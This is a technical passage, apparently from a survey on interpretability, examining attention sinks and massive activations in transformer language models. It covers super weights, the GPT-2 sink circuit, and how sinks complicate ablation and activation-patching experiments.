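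With a head dimension of 128, a modest overlap of $q_i \cdot w_c = 1$ gives a score of 5.7. If 63 other tokens all have a score of zero, the first token receives 82% of the attention. A head therefore has a sink exactly when its queries usually have a positive component along $w_c$. If the first token has two or three large coordinates, its key is a nearly fixed combination of the corresponding $w_c$ vectors.

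Sun, Canziani and colleagues illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of queries and keys for one head with a sink and one without, which is weak evidence, but their retraining results are stronger. If heads need room to keep the sink's key apart from ordinary keys, smaller heads should form sinks less often. Raising the head dimension from 8 to 128 with the number of heads fixed increased the share of heads with a sink from 4% to 46%. When the total size of the attention layer was kept constant instead, the share was 11% with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52% with 16 heads of dimension 256.

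In the six models that *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* examined, the sinks appear at about the depth where the BOS token's norm jumps. This fits the account, but a match in depth can't show which causes which.

### One weight, one coordinate or one layer

The search for the origin of massive activations began with single weights. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero raised perplexity on the WikiText-2 benchmark from 5.67 to 1,211 and lowered average accuracy on a set of standard tasks from 70% to 35%, about the level of guessing. Removing 7,000 of the model's other largest weights instead lowered accuracy only to 69%. The paper calls the one weight a super weight. Most of the models it examines have between one and three, and Phi-3-mini has six.

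Super weights are always in the down-projection of an MLP, usually in an early layer. An analyst can find them with one prompt by recording the largest input and output of $W_{\text{down}}$ in each layer. When both jump in the same layer, the index of the largest output is the super weight's row, and the index of the largest input is its column. In Llama 2 7B, the super weight found this way is in layer 2, at row 2533, column 7890. Coordinate 2533 is one of the two that carry massive activations in that model. In the quadratic form, a super weight is one of the large entries $w_{ki}$.

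Removing the super weight from Llama-7B reduced the massive activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation to its original value but left the weight at zero, the model recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. The weight also acts on every other token in the text, so the damage from removing it doesn't measure the effect of the massive activation alone.

Fine-tuning only the super weights doesn't work either. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) describes experiments that froze everything except the 100 to 8,192 largest ones.

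*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* extends the idea to models that send each token through only a few of many MLPs, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, and removing three of them makes it produce repetitive, uninformative text. These three experts have extreme outliers in the output of their down-projection.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked instead at the input to the MLP. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, they found that the first token has a value of about 8.8 in coordinate 894, while its other coordinates are below 2 in size. To test whether this coordinate matters, they took random vectors, moved the largest value in each to coordinate 894, and fed them to the MLP. This produced massive activations in the output, but moving the largest value to coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

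Their explanation also ends in a quadratic form. If coordinate $c$ of the input has a large positive value $x$, the gate of neuron $i$ opens only if its weight on $c$ is positive, and the output approaches

$$F(h) \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\,g_{ic} > 0} g_{ic}\,u_{ic}\,w_i$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, nearly all the weight in this sum falls on column 1417, whose few large entries match the model's massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the trigger is coordinate 310 and the main columns are 10411 and 7890. Column 7890 is also the column of the super weight that Yu and colleagues found by a different method.

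Mao and colleagues object that SiLU is not close to the identity in most models. They compared the gate readings before and after SiLU for the first token of random sequences. If SiLU changed nothing, the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths would both be 1. The values were 0.97 and 0.81 in Llama 2 7B, which they accept as approximately satisfying the assumption, but 0.86 and 0.62 in LLaMA-3.2-1B and only 0.23 and 0.16 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

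The objection is correct for the full sum over neurons, but it weakens the quadratic account less than one might conclude from these numbers. The comparison includes every neuron in the layer, and SiLU sets many negative gate readings close to zero. The few neurons that produce the massive activation can still have large positive gate readings, where SiLU acts like the identity. The formula of Mao and colleagues relies on this. The two accounts would coincide if $s_\star$ pointed almost entirely along one coordinate and the sum included only neurons with open gates.

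A bigger problem for single-coordinate control is their own test of attention sinks. They overwrote only coordinate 894 of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B and measured attention in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of that attention, and its share stayed about the same for every value down to −2.5, including zero. It dropped to 46% only at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations had also disappeared. So a strongly negative value can switch the sink off, but the usual value of 8.8 isn't needed to keep it on, and other coordinates must be able to maintain it. Some of the remaining 46% may come from early positions, which have few tokens to attend to.

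Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, trace massive activations to the combined effect of one layer's normalisation and MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, this is layer 7. The first token's large coordinates there coincide with large learned scales in the RMSNorm before the MLP, so its vector is much longer than the other tokens' after normalisation. The MLP then amplifies it further. Sun, Canziani and colleagues fold the learned scales into the next weight matrix, so their $S_k$ already includes this effect, and the two groups are partly describing the same computation.

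When Shi and colleagues removed the RMSNorm, the massive activation persisted but was much smaller. When they removed the MLP, it still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. This is hard to reconcile with an origin in a single layer, since something outside that MLP could evidently produce large values. They also saw an attention sink in layer 7, where attention runs before the MLP. Yang and Song found the same order in some prompts for Qwen3-8B, with a sink at layer 3 and the jump in magnitude later, so the massive activation can't have caused the sink in either case.

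The four groups examined overlapping sets of models, so the locations they report can be compared. The table converts these to layer numbers that start from one. Shi and colleagues' numbers appear as printed because, when read as counting from one, they agree with the others for most models.

| Model | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
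| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | – | 2 | – | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4 and 5 | – | – | 4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | – | – | 7 |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3 and 5 | – | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 2 (DeepSeek-R1 distilled version) | 6 |

The disagreement over Phi-3-mini could come from counting layers from zero or from one, but that can't explain the disagreement over Llama 3.1 8B. Shi and colleagues place the jump at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned version, while Mao and colleagues find it at layer 2 in a model fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Yu and colleagues found super weights at identical coordinates in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama 2 7B. The norm of the first token keeps rising after the jump in Llama 3.1, so the reported layer may depend on how each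 paper defines the jump.

Shi and colleagues also report that large values reappear at the first token in the last two layers, but do not explain why. These values could be the outputs of the cancelling blocks, which are as large as the massive activations.

### A different circuit in GPT-2

GPT-2 lacks several features that the Llama mechanism depends on. Its MLP doesn't multiply two projections of the input. GPT-2 also adds a learned position embedding to each token embedding, so it doesn't need attention to mark the first token as first, and its queries and keys include learned biases. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) showed how the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, uses these parts to create an attention sink.

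With biases $b_Q$ and $b_K$, and with $x_i$ for the input at position $i$, the attention score before scaling is

$$(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) + (W_Q x_i)\cdot b_K + b_Q\cdot(W_K x_j) + b_Q \cdot b_K$$

The second and fourth terms are the same for every target $j$, so softmax cancels them. The third term depends on the target but not on the attending position. If it is large for the first token, every later position will attend more to that token, regardless of its query.

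Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the large third term back to the first position's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns this embedding into a vector with extreme values in coordinates 138, 378 and 447. In most later layers, the key weights and the query bias are aligned on these coordinates, which makes the third term large and creates the sink.

They tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, drawn equally from film reviews, mathematics problems and code. The table gives the average attention that tokens in the second half of each text paid to the first token in layers 4 to 11.

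| Change to the model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Replace the first position's embedding with the second's | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed signals of positions 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw embeddings of positions 1 and 2 at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the first token's own embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 |
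| Remove all position embeddings | 0.099 |
| Set key weights to zero at the three extreme coordinates | 0.367 |
| Set key weights to zero at three random coordinates | 0.563 |

If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 0.034 of it in this test. Swapping the processed signals brings the first token's attention to that level, while swapping the raw embeddings barely changes it. This is good evidence that later layers respond to the MLP's version of the position signal. The evidence for the query bias is weaker. The first token still gets seven times an even share when the bias is removed, so other parts of the model must contribute. Skipping every MLP disrupts so much of the model that the result provides little evidence about the first MLP in particular.

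The circuit can't be universal because, as Ran-Milo and colleagues point out, sinks also form in models without query biases, without MLPs and without position embeddings. They examined only one small model, and a larger model with the same design might split the computation differently among its components.

### Gradient pressure during training

All these accounts describe a finished model. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, ask why training would produce massive activations in the first place, and their answer reverses the usual order. Training adjusts weights using gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each value in the network. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for position $t$, the gradient at the value vector of token $s$ is

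$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} A_{ts}\, g_t$$

A token that many later positions attend to also receives gradients from them. In small Llama-style models, Chen and Yao found that the gradients of keys and values peak sharply at the first token, and that the peak is larger for values.

A massive activation reduces this pressure because RMSNorm divides gradients as well as activations by the vector's size. In the example with one coordinate raised to 1,000, the vector's root-mean-square size rises from 1 to about 15.7, so the maximum gradient that can pass back through the normalisation falls by the same factor. The measured gradients shrank almost exactly in inverse proportion to activation size. On this view, attention sinks come first in training and massive activations develop in response.

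To test the idea, Chen and Yao gave the model another way to weaken these gradients. They replaced each value vector $v$ with

$$\hat{v} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\,v$$

This leaves long value vectors almost unchanged and shrinks short ones, which sink tokens usually have. In models of 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters trained from scratch with this change, the sinks were as strong as without it, the first token's activations were clearly smaller, and validation loss was slightly lower. But the change also alters the forward pass by shrinking what attention writes at the first token, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of weaker gradients from that of different activations.

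A result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues also seems to go against the gradient account. They trained a model in which only positions from 1,024 to 4,096 counted towards the loss. The share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 13%, yet the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. If sinks create the pressure for massive activations, fewer sinks should have meant smaller activations. The gradient account could still be right, because they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, a length at which this model had received no direct training. The model may have had more sinks at the later positions that produced its gradients.

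The reversed order in training is compatible with Sun, Canziani and colleagues' account of the forward pass. Sinks could form early in training by some other means, make massive activations more likely to develop, and later depend on them. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of sinks, and argues that the two jointly limit how much attention mixes tokens.

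### Removing massive activations while keeping sinks

If sinks required massive activations, a model trained without massive activations should have no sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, changing only the normalisation. They scored sinks at any token in the first half of the text, using the usual cut-off of 0.3.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
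|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalising only queries and keys at the input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function of each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

An extra RMSNorm on the output limits how much each block can add to the stream, so no block can add a massive activation in a single step. The bounded function in the last row, called DynamicTanh, handles each coordinate separately, so a massive activation in one coordinate no longer shrinks the others as it usually would. In all three altered models, the largest activation fell by at least 86%, while sinks remained common and perplexity did not get worse.

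Small differences in the share of heads with a sink mean little here, because training the standard model on twice as many tokens raised its share from 46% to 63%. More importantly, no change in normalisation came close to eliminating sinks. These models must mark the first token in some other way, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't identify, but they found that adding a gate to attention can remove both kinds of hub.

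Gemma 2 also has an extra output normalisation but still develops massive activations, so the normalisation alone does not prevent them. A learned scale follows it, so a coordinate can gain a moderate amount at every layer and become very large by the end. This fits the gradual build-up that Chen, Tian and colleagues measured in Gemma models.

A second set of retrained models shows that the quadratic amplifier is not essential either. With an older MLP design that doesn't multiply two projections of the input, the largest activation was 3,369, compared with 3,818 in the standard model. It was 688 with a single linear layer in place of each MLP, and 637 with attention layers only. All of these models had more sinks than the standard one. The linear-layer and attention-only models built up their large values over several layers, whereas both MLP designs produced most of the growth in a single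 step. The derivation therefore explains how Llama-style models produce massive activations, but other architectures produce them in other ways.

Short causal chains can thus explain hubs. In Llama 2 7B, the chain runs from the first token's attention to itself, through a few neurons in layer 2, to a few coordinates that nearly every later head can read. In GPT-2, it runs from a position embedding through the first MLP to three coordinates that the key weights and query bias amplify. Because the chains have different parts, a circuit found in one model is only a hypothesis about another. For a new model with Llama-style MLPs, an analyst can start by using the one-prompt search to find the layer and neuron, then overwrite the suspected trigger at the first token. The analyst should try several replacement values, since in LLaMA-3.2-1B a test with zero alone would have shown no effect on the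 sink.

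## Testing what an attention sink does

What an attention head writes depends on the value vectors of the tokens it attends to as well as on its attention weights. Two heads can both put 90% of their attention on the first token and have quite different effects. Let $a_i$ be the attention that position $i$ gives to a sink $s$, and let $\tilde o_i$ be the output the head would have with the sink masked and the remaining weights rescaled to sum to one. The head's actual output is then

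$$o_i = a_i v_s + (1-a_i)\,\tilde o_i$$

If the sink's value vector $v_s$ is close to zero, attention to the sink scales down the head's output, so 90% attention to it leaves about a tenth of what the head would output without the sink. If $v_s$ is sizeable, the head adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to the sink.

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) calls the two cases adaptive no-op and broadcast. In an adaptive no-op, the head turns off for some tokens and stays active for others. In a broadcast, the sink supplies a shared update, which may carry information the sink token has collected from elsewhere. The survey by Su and colleagues includes low information content in its definition of a sink. This rules out broadcast in advance, but an analyst has to test whether it occurs.

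In a causal language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so a sink there can broadcast only a vector that depends on that token. The vector from a sink at a later full stop can also depend on the tokens before it.

### Two diagnostics

Fesser and colleagues separate the cases with two measurements. One is the length of the sink's value vector divided by the average length of the other tokens' value vectors. The other is the stable rank of the head's update. If $U$ is the matrix with one row of output per token, then

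$$\text{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

where the numerator is the sum of all squared entries and the denominator is the square of the largest singular value. A stable rank of 1 means that every row is a multiple of the same vector. A short value vector indicates a no-op. A value vector of ordinary length together with a stable rank near 1 indicates a broadcast.

In principle, a head could also produce a zero output by cancelling a long sink value with the values of other tokens. Fesser and colleagues prove that a strong sink leaves little room for this. If every token gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention, the head's output is never longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then

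$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $V = 5$, the sink's value vector can be at most 0.37 long.

They checked the diagnostics on small models trained to do one job or the other. In the no-op task, a single head had to leave some tokens unchanged and erase others. Tokens that needed no update gave 99.3% of their attention to a dedicated first token, while tokens that needed one gave it 1.2%. The dedicated token's value vector had a length of 0.063, against 7.87 for ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector raised the error to 0.500. The attention to the sink could therefore have carried a large update, but the sink's own value vector was close to zero.

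In the broadcast task, a two-layer model had to pick out one token by its content and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Both layers gave the chosen token over 90% of their attention, but the second layer carried the content. Fesser and colleagues tested this by replacing the chosen token's value vector with the chosen token's value from another sequence. In the second layer, the output changed almost exactly as it should if the other sequence's content had been broadcast (the cosine similarity between the actual and expected change was 0.94). In the first layer, the similarity was only 0.16. The first layer is still needed for the computation. Setting the value vector to zero there raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, compared with 3.07 in the second layer, so the size of the error alone doesn't show which layer carries the content.

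### Sinks in trained vision models

Fesser and colleagues applied the diagnostics to vision transformers, which split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. These models have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. In the largest DINOv2 model, sinks fell into two groups. In early and middle layers, most sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, a second group had ordinary value vectors and updates with a stable rank near 1.

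Interventions mostly confirmed the labels. For no-op sinks, zeroing the value vector hardly changed the final representation of the image, while inserting an ordinary value vector or removing the attention to the sink changed it much more. For broadcast sinks, zeroing the value vector had a large effect, but replacing it with the head's average sink value, or with the sink value from a different image, had a much smaller one. Broadcast sinks therefore seem to add something close to a constant, with little sign that they pass on what is in the image. Sun, Chen and colleagues had earlier described attention to massive activations in language models similarly, as an implicit bias added to the attention output.

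If sinks have two functions, an architectural change that replaces one might leave the other in place. Fesser and colleagues trained vision models with a gate, which multiplies the attention output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. They also tried a global pathway, which pools all tokens into one vector and adds it back to each token. They combined this pathway with a penalty that discourages attention from writing the same update to every token.

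| Variant | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy | Segmentation score (VOC 2012) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% | 0.601 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% | 0.595 |
| Global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% | 0.527 |
| Gate, pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% | 0.610 |

The gate removed the no-op sinks but increased the number of broadcast sinks about 40-fold. The variant with the fewest sinks had the worst scores, so fewer sinks did not mean a better model.

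The counts are small, however, since 3.80 sinks per image is about 1% of the models' 368 heads outside the first layer. Each row also comes from a single training run, and the two models with the pathway started from a different initial scaling. The fall in no-op sinks depends on the counting rule. The table counts a sink if at least 90% of tokens give it half their attention. If every token has to do so, the baseline has at most 0.02 no-op sinks per image, and the gate has almost nothing to remove. The rise in broadcast sinks appears under both rules.

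Adding registers, which are extra learned tokens that correspond to no part of the image, mainly moved the sinks. In a DINOv2 model with four registers, the registers received nearly all the attention that had gone to other sinks. Most of the new sinks were no-ops and a smaller group were broadcasts, much as before.

Gates had a different effect in language models. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added a gate computed from the current token's representation, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46% to 4.5%, with no loss in perplexity. That share includes both kinds of sink, so it showed no sign of a surge in broadcast sinks. A gate with fixed values left the share at 42%, and one that depended only on position left it at 41%. Only a gate that can respond to the context seems to replace the sink, which is good evidence that most sinks in these models work as input-dependent switches.

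### Short-range context and mixing

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also propose that sinks bias heads towards nearby tokens. A sink can do this by setting a threshold, so that the head writes strongly when a nearby token matches and writes little otherwise. Suppose a head has 1,000 distant tokens with a score of 0 each and a sink with a score of 9. The distant tokens together get 11% of the attention, instead of the 100% they would get without the sink. If a nearby token then matches with a score of 12, it gets 95%. The sink can't change the balance between near and distant tokens, because it scales down all the other weights by the same factor.

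Their evidence is that heads with sinks mostly attend to tokens near the current one, and that sinks become rare when the training loss leaves out early positions. Sinks appeared in 42% to 46% of heads in models trained on all positions up to 256, 1,024 or 4,096, compared with 1.2% in a model trained only on positions 2,048 to 4,096. However, they measured sinks only on short texts, as in their other long-context runs.

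In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue instead that sinks limit how much tokens mix. Attention repeatedly averages tokens together, and in a deep model with a long context their representations can become hard to tell apart. They bound how far a small change to one token can affect another by summing the product of the attention weights along every chain of attention between them. If every head gives 80% of its attention to a sink, a chain of three steps between ordinary tokens keeps $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of the weight it would have without sinks. The bound treats attention weights as fixed, so it ignores any effect of the change on where heads attend.

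To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the change spread. The change spread much further when they removed the BOS token. But removing BOS may also have damaged the model in other ways, and a damaged model might spread changes more widely for reasons that have little to do with what a sink usually does. In their own small models, trained with BOS always as the first token, removing it eliminated the sinks and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

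Their account also predicts more sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer contexts. At a strict cut-off of 0.8, 46% of heads had a sink in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compared with 73% with 70 billion and 78% with 405 billion. Models of 120 million parameters had almost no sinks when trained on contexts of 128 tokens, but sinks were common when the contexts were long. The context-length result seems to conflict with that of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, whose results were flat across context lengths. However, their shortest context was 256 tokens, and the effect may level off by that length.

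The two proposals are hard to separate by experiment because they describe the same operation. A head that writes less when nothing nearby matches also mixes fewer distant tokens. Both proposals hold that attention to a sink controls how much a head writes, which is the useful part for circuit analysis. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need a sink for tasks where a head must act only after a trigger. The theorem guarantees a sink in at least one head, and in the paper's deeper trained models only some heads had one.

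### Removing heads that attend to the sink

If a head with a strong sink is inactive, removing it should not hurt the model's performance. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They compared 12 ways to score a head's inactivity, set the outputs of the selected heads to zero, and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

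When they selected heads by attention to the first token, they could zero an average of 4.6% of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of the original. Using the best of their other scores for each model raised this to 12.2%. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output, divided by the average for its layer. This fits the formula at the start of this section, where attention to the sink is only one of the things that determine how much a head writes. The gap between the attention score and the others was largest in the OLMo models, where they could zero 0.4% to 2.1% of heads using the attention score and 8% to 21% using the other scores.

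Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the heads separately for each input, and a head that was inactive on one question could be active on the next, so these percentages don't mean that an analyst can delete an eighth of a model's heads. They also chose the best score for each model on the same exam that they report, so 12.2% may be slightly optimistic. They cite an earlier test in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), where the effect of zeroing a head in Llama 2 7B depended on whether the text came from Wikipedia or GitHub.

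In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads permanently. They ranked heads by attention to BOS and zeroed the part of the output matrix belonging to the highest-ranked ones. The table gives results before and after removal. For the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they removed 12.5% of heads in every model.

| Model | Heads removed | Multiple-choice average | Perplexity | GSM8K |
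|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 12.5% | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39.2% → 26.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86.1% → 31.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 71.6% → 69.4% | 10.2 → 13.6 | 71.5% → 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 67.3% → 63.1% | 7.7 → 20.6 | 49.1% → 44.5% |

The paper's conclusion that these heads are largely redundant is reasonable for multiple-choice tests, where the model only ranks a few given answers, but Qwen3-4B lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy in mathematics. Removing any one of the heads with strong sinks had almost no effect on MMLU. Either their small contributions add up, or each head is active on some tokens that MMLU doesn't test.

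A high sink score is therefore weak evidence that a head does nothing. In models that take in sound and images as well as text, *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) found that removing heads with similar sink scores could either raise or lower performance. Zeroing a head also removes any constant it adds through a broadcast. Some of the damage in Sok and colleagues' experiments might come from losing these constants. Replacing each head's output with its average would have tested this.

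### Zero or mean

The choice between zero and the average matters even more for massive activations. In 2024, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting these activations to zero broke LLaMA2-7B, while setting them to their averages did no harm. The same happened in LLaMA2-13B, where perplexity rose from 4.88 to 5,729 with zeros and stayed at 4.88 with averages. Zeroing an equal number of median-sized activations had no effect in either model.

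The spread of the values explains the contrast. Over 100 texts, the largest activation averaged 2,557 in LLaMA2-7B (standard deviation 141) and −1,277.5 in LLaMA2-13B (standard deviation 14.6). Zero is 18 standard deviations from the mean in the smaller model and 87 in the larger one, so the experiment put both models in a state that ordinary text never produces.

An activation can be written as $a = \mu + (a-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is its average. Zeroing the activation removes both terms, while replacing it with its average removes only the second. Sun, Chen and colleagues' result means that the model depends on $\mu$ but hardly at all on how $a$ varies around it. These activations are important in the sense that a bias term or a normalisation weight is important. It would be misleading to say that they are "important for recalling capital cities", because they are equally necessary for everything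 else and carry almost no information about which city to name.

### Why patching shows nothing at a shared first token

Patching the residual vector at position 1 between two prompts that start with the same token changes nothing, which is an even starker result than replacing it with the average. In a causal model, this vector starts as the embedding of the first token, plus a position embedding in some models. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so attention there just applies a fixed linear map to its own normalised vector. Normalisation and MLP layers work on each position separately. The vector at position 1 therefore depends only on the first token at every layer.

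The same argument works for any shared opening. If two prompts have the same first $p$ tokens, all their activations at positions 1 to $p$ are identical, apart from rounding. Patching any of these activations from one run to the other therefore has zero effect, and the attribution patching estimate is also zero because $a'-a = 0$.

This also affects tests that replace activations with their average. If every text starts with BOS, the first token's activations are the same in every text, so the replacement can't change anything. Sun, Chen and colleagues' result doesn't have this problem because they left out BOS by default, so the first token varied.

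A small example uses one head at the last position of "The Colosseum is in" and of a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, both starting with a BOS token. The BOS token has a score of 5 and a value of 0. The landmark has a score of 3 and a value of +10 for the Eiffel Tower or −10 for the Colosseum. To represent a longer prompt, the example also includes ten other tokens with scores and values of 0. Positive outputs favour Paris and negative outputs favour Rome. The BOS token gets $e^5/(e^5+e^3+10)$, or 83%, of the attention, and the landmark gets 11.3%. Suppose zeroing the massive activation lowers the BOS token's score to 0 and leaves its value at 0.

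| Change to the Colosseum run | Attention to the landmark | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3% | −1.13 |
| Copy the first token's activations from the Eiffel Tower run | 11.3% | −1.13 |
| Copy the landmark's value from the Eiffel Tower run | 11.3% | +1.13 |
| Zero the first token's massive activation | 64.6% | −6.46 |

Zeroing makes the output almost six times as large, but it doesn't move the answer towards Paris. It removes the first token's control over the size of the output, and would do the same in the Eiffel Tower run. Patching the first token has no effect because this control is already the same in both runs. Both results are valid, since patching tests what distinguishes the two prompts and zeroing tests what the head needs to work normally.

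### Where the zero result doesn't hold

The argument does not cover sinks that come after the prompts diverge. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2. LLaMA2-7B also has them at the first full stop or line break, and Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 have them at various delimiters and at words such as "and" or "of". In "The Colosseum is old. It is in", the full stop follows the landmark and could carry information about it. Normalisation makes that token's vector nearly constant, so any information there is probably faint, but this has to be measured.

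A more extreme case occurs when one prompt has an early full stop where the other has a comma. In LLaMA2-7B, the full stop may have a massive activation that the comma lacks, and patching that position then adds or removes a value in the thousands. This could make punctuation appear to have a large causal effect on the answer. Using the same punctuation in both prompts avoids the problem. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* reports that on ordinary prose, Llama-3.1-8B has a sink only at the start token, and suggests that this is because it was trained on more code, where delimiters carry meaning. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) recommends finding later sinks in a new model by looking for tokens that receive high attention and have short value vectors.

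Even when the sink's activations are identical in both runs, other tokens may attend to it by different amounts. Suppose the last token's query gives the first token a score of 7 instead of 5 in the Colosseum run. The landmark's attention drops from 11.3% to 1.8%, and the output shrinks from −1.13 to −0.18. Patching the first token still has no effect, because its key and value are the same in both runs. Patching the query at the last position, or the head's attention weights, restores the output to −1.13. An analyst who patches only residual vectors at the first token would wrongly conclude that the sink plays no part in the sixfold change in the head's output.

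The zero result also depends on the prompts having the same first token, which they may not if the tokenizer adds no BOS. The result does not hold in BERT or vision transformers, where the first token attends to all the other tokens.

### When a sink belongs in a circuit

A sink belongs in a reported circuit if it differs between the prompts being compared and that difference changes the model's behaviour. The analyst can test this by swapping two things between the runs, one at a time: the sink's value vector and the amount of attention that later tokens give it. If swapping the value vector changes the answer, the sink carries information and should appear as a node with its own inputs. If swapping the attention changes the answer, the circuit should include the sink as the position the head attends to when it is inactive, along with whatever changes the query.

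If neither swap has an effect but zeroing does, the sink is a fixed background condition. The report should then state that the circuit works with the first token intact. Tests that ablate everything outside the circuit should also leave that token at its usual values. Otherwise, the damage from losing the sink will look like evidence that the circuit is incomplete.

Under this rule, the same sink can count as part of the circuit or as background, depending on the comparison. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and to BOS otherwise. Among the tokens they plotted, BOS has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. In a comparison between "it's" and "it is", attention to BOS is one of the head's two behaviors, and a diagram with only the apostrophe would omit how the head contributes little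 elsewhere. In a comparison between two sentences about landmarks with no apostrophes, the head attends to BOS in both runs, so the sink is background.

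## Attribution patching when attention is saturated

An analyst with thousands of candidate components usually starts with attribution patching to estimate each one's effect, then runs exact patching only on those with the largest estimates. Underestimates do more harm than overestimates, which exact patching exposes, because the analyst never patches the underestimated component and leaves it out of the circuit. Attribution patching is likely to underestimate heads that give nearly all their attention to a sink, because the softmax gradient is close to zero when attention is that concentrated.

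### The estimate and its error

Let $\delta = a' - a$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation. A Taylor expansion of the output $m$ around $a$ gives

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) = \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

The first term on the right is the attribution patching estimate. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $m$ with respect to $a$, so the second term measures how much the slope changes in the direction of the patch. $\Phi$ is the remainder. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that $|\Phi| \le L\lVert\delta\rVert^3/6$ if the Hessian changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between the unpatched and patched activations. Halving $\delta$ would cut the second-order term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth, but the analyst can't choose the size of $\delta$ because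 the two prompts determine it.

In some cases the second-order term accounts for the whole error of the gradient estimate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query $Q = 4X$ and a key $K = 5X$, whose product is $20X^2$ because both depend on the same input. Moving $X$ from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient at $X = 3$ is 120, which gives an estimated fall of 360. Adding the second-order term, $\tfrac{1}{2}\times 40\times 3^2 = 180$, reduces the estimated fall to the correct 180.

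### How a sink can hide an effect

Suppose a head at the last position attends to two tokens, a sink with a score of 6 and a content token with a score of 0. The content token gets $1/(1+e^6)$, or 0.25%, of the attention. Patching in the query from the other run, which matches the content token much better, raises the content token's score to 8 and leaves the sink's at 6, so the content token gets $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.

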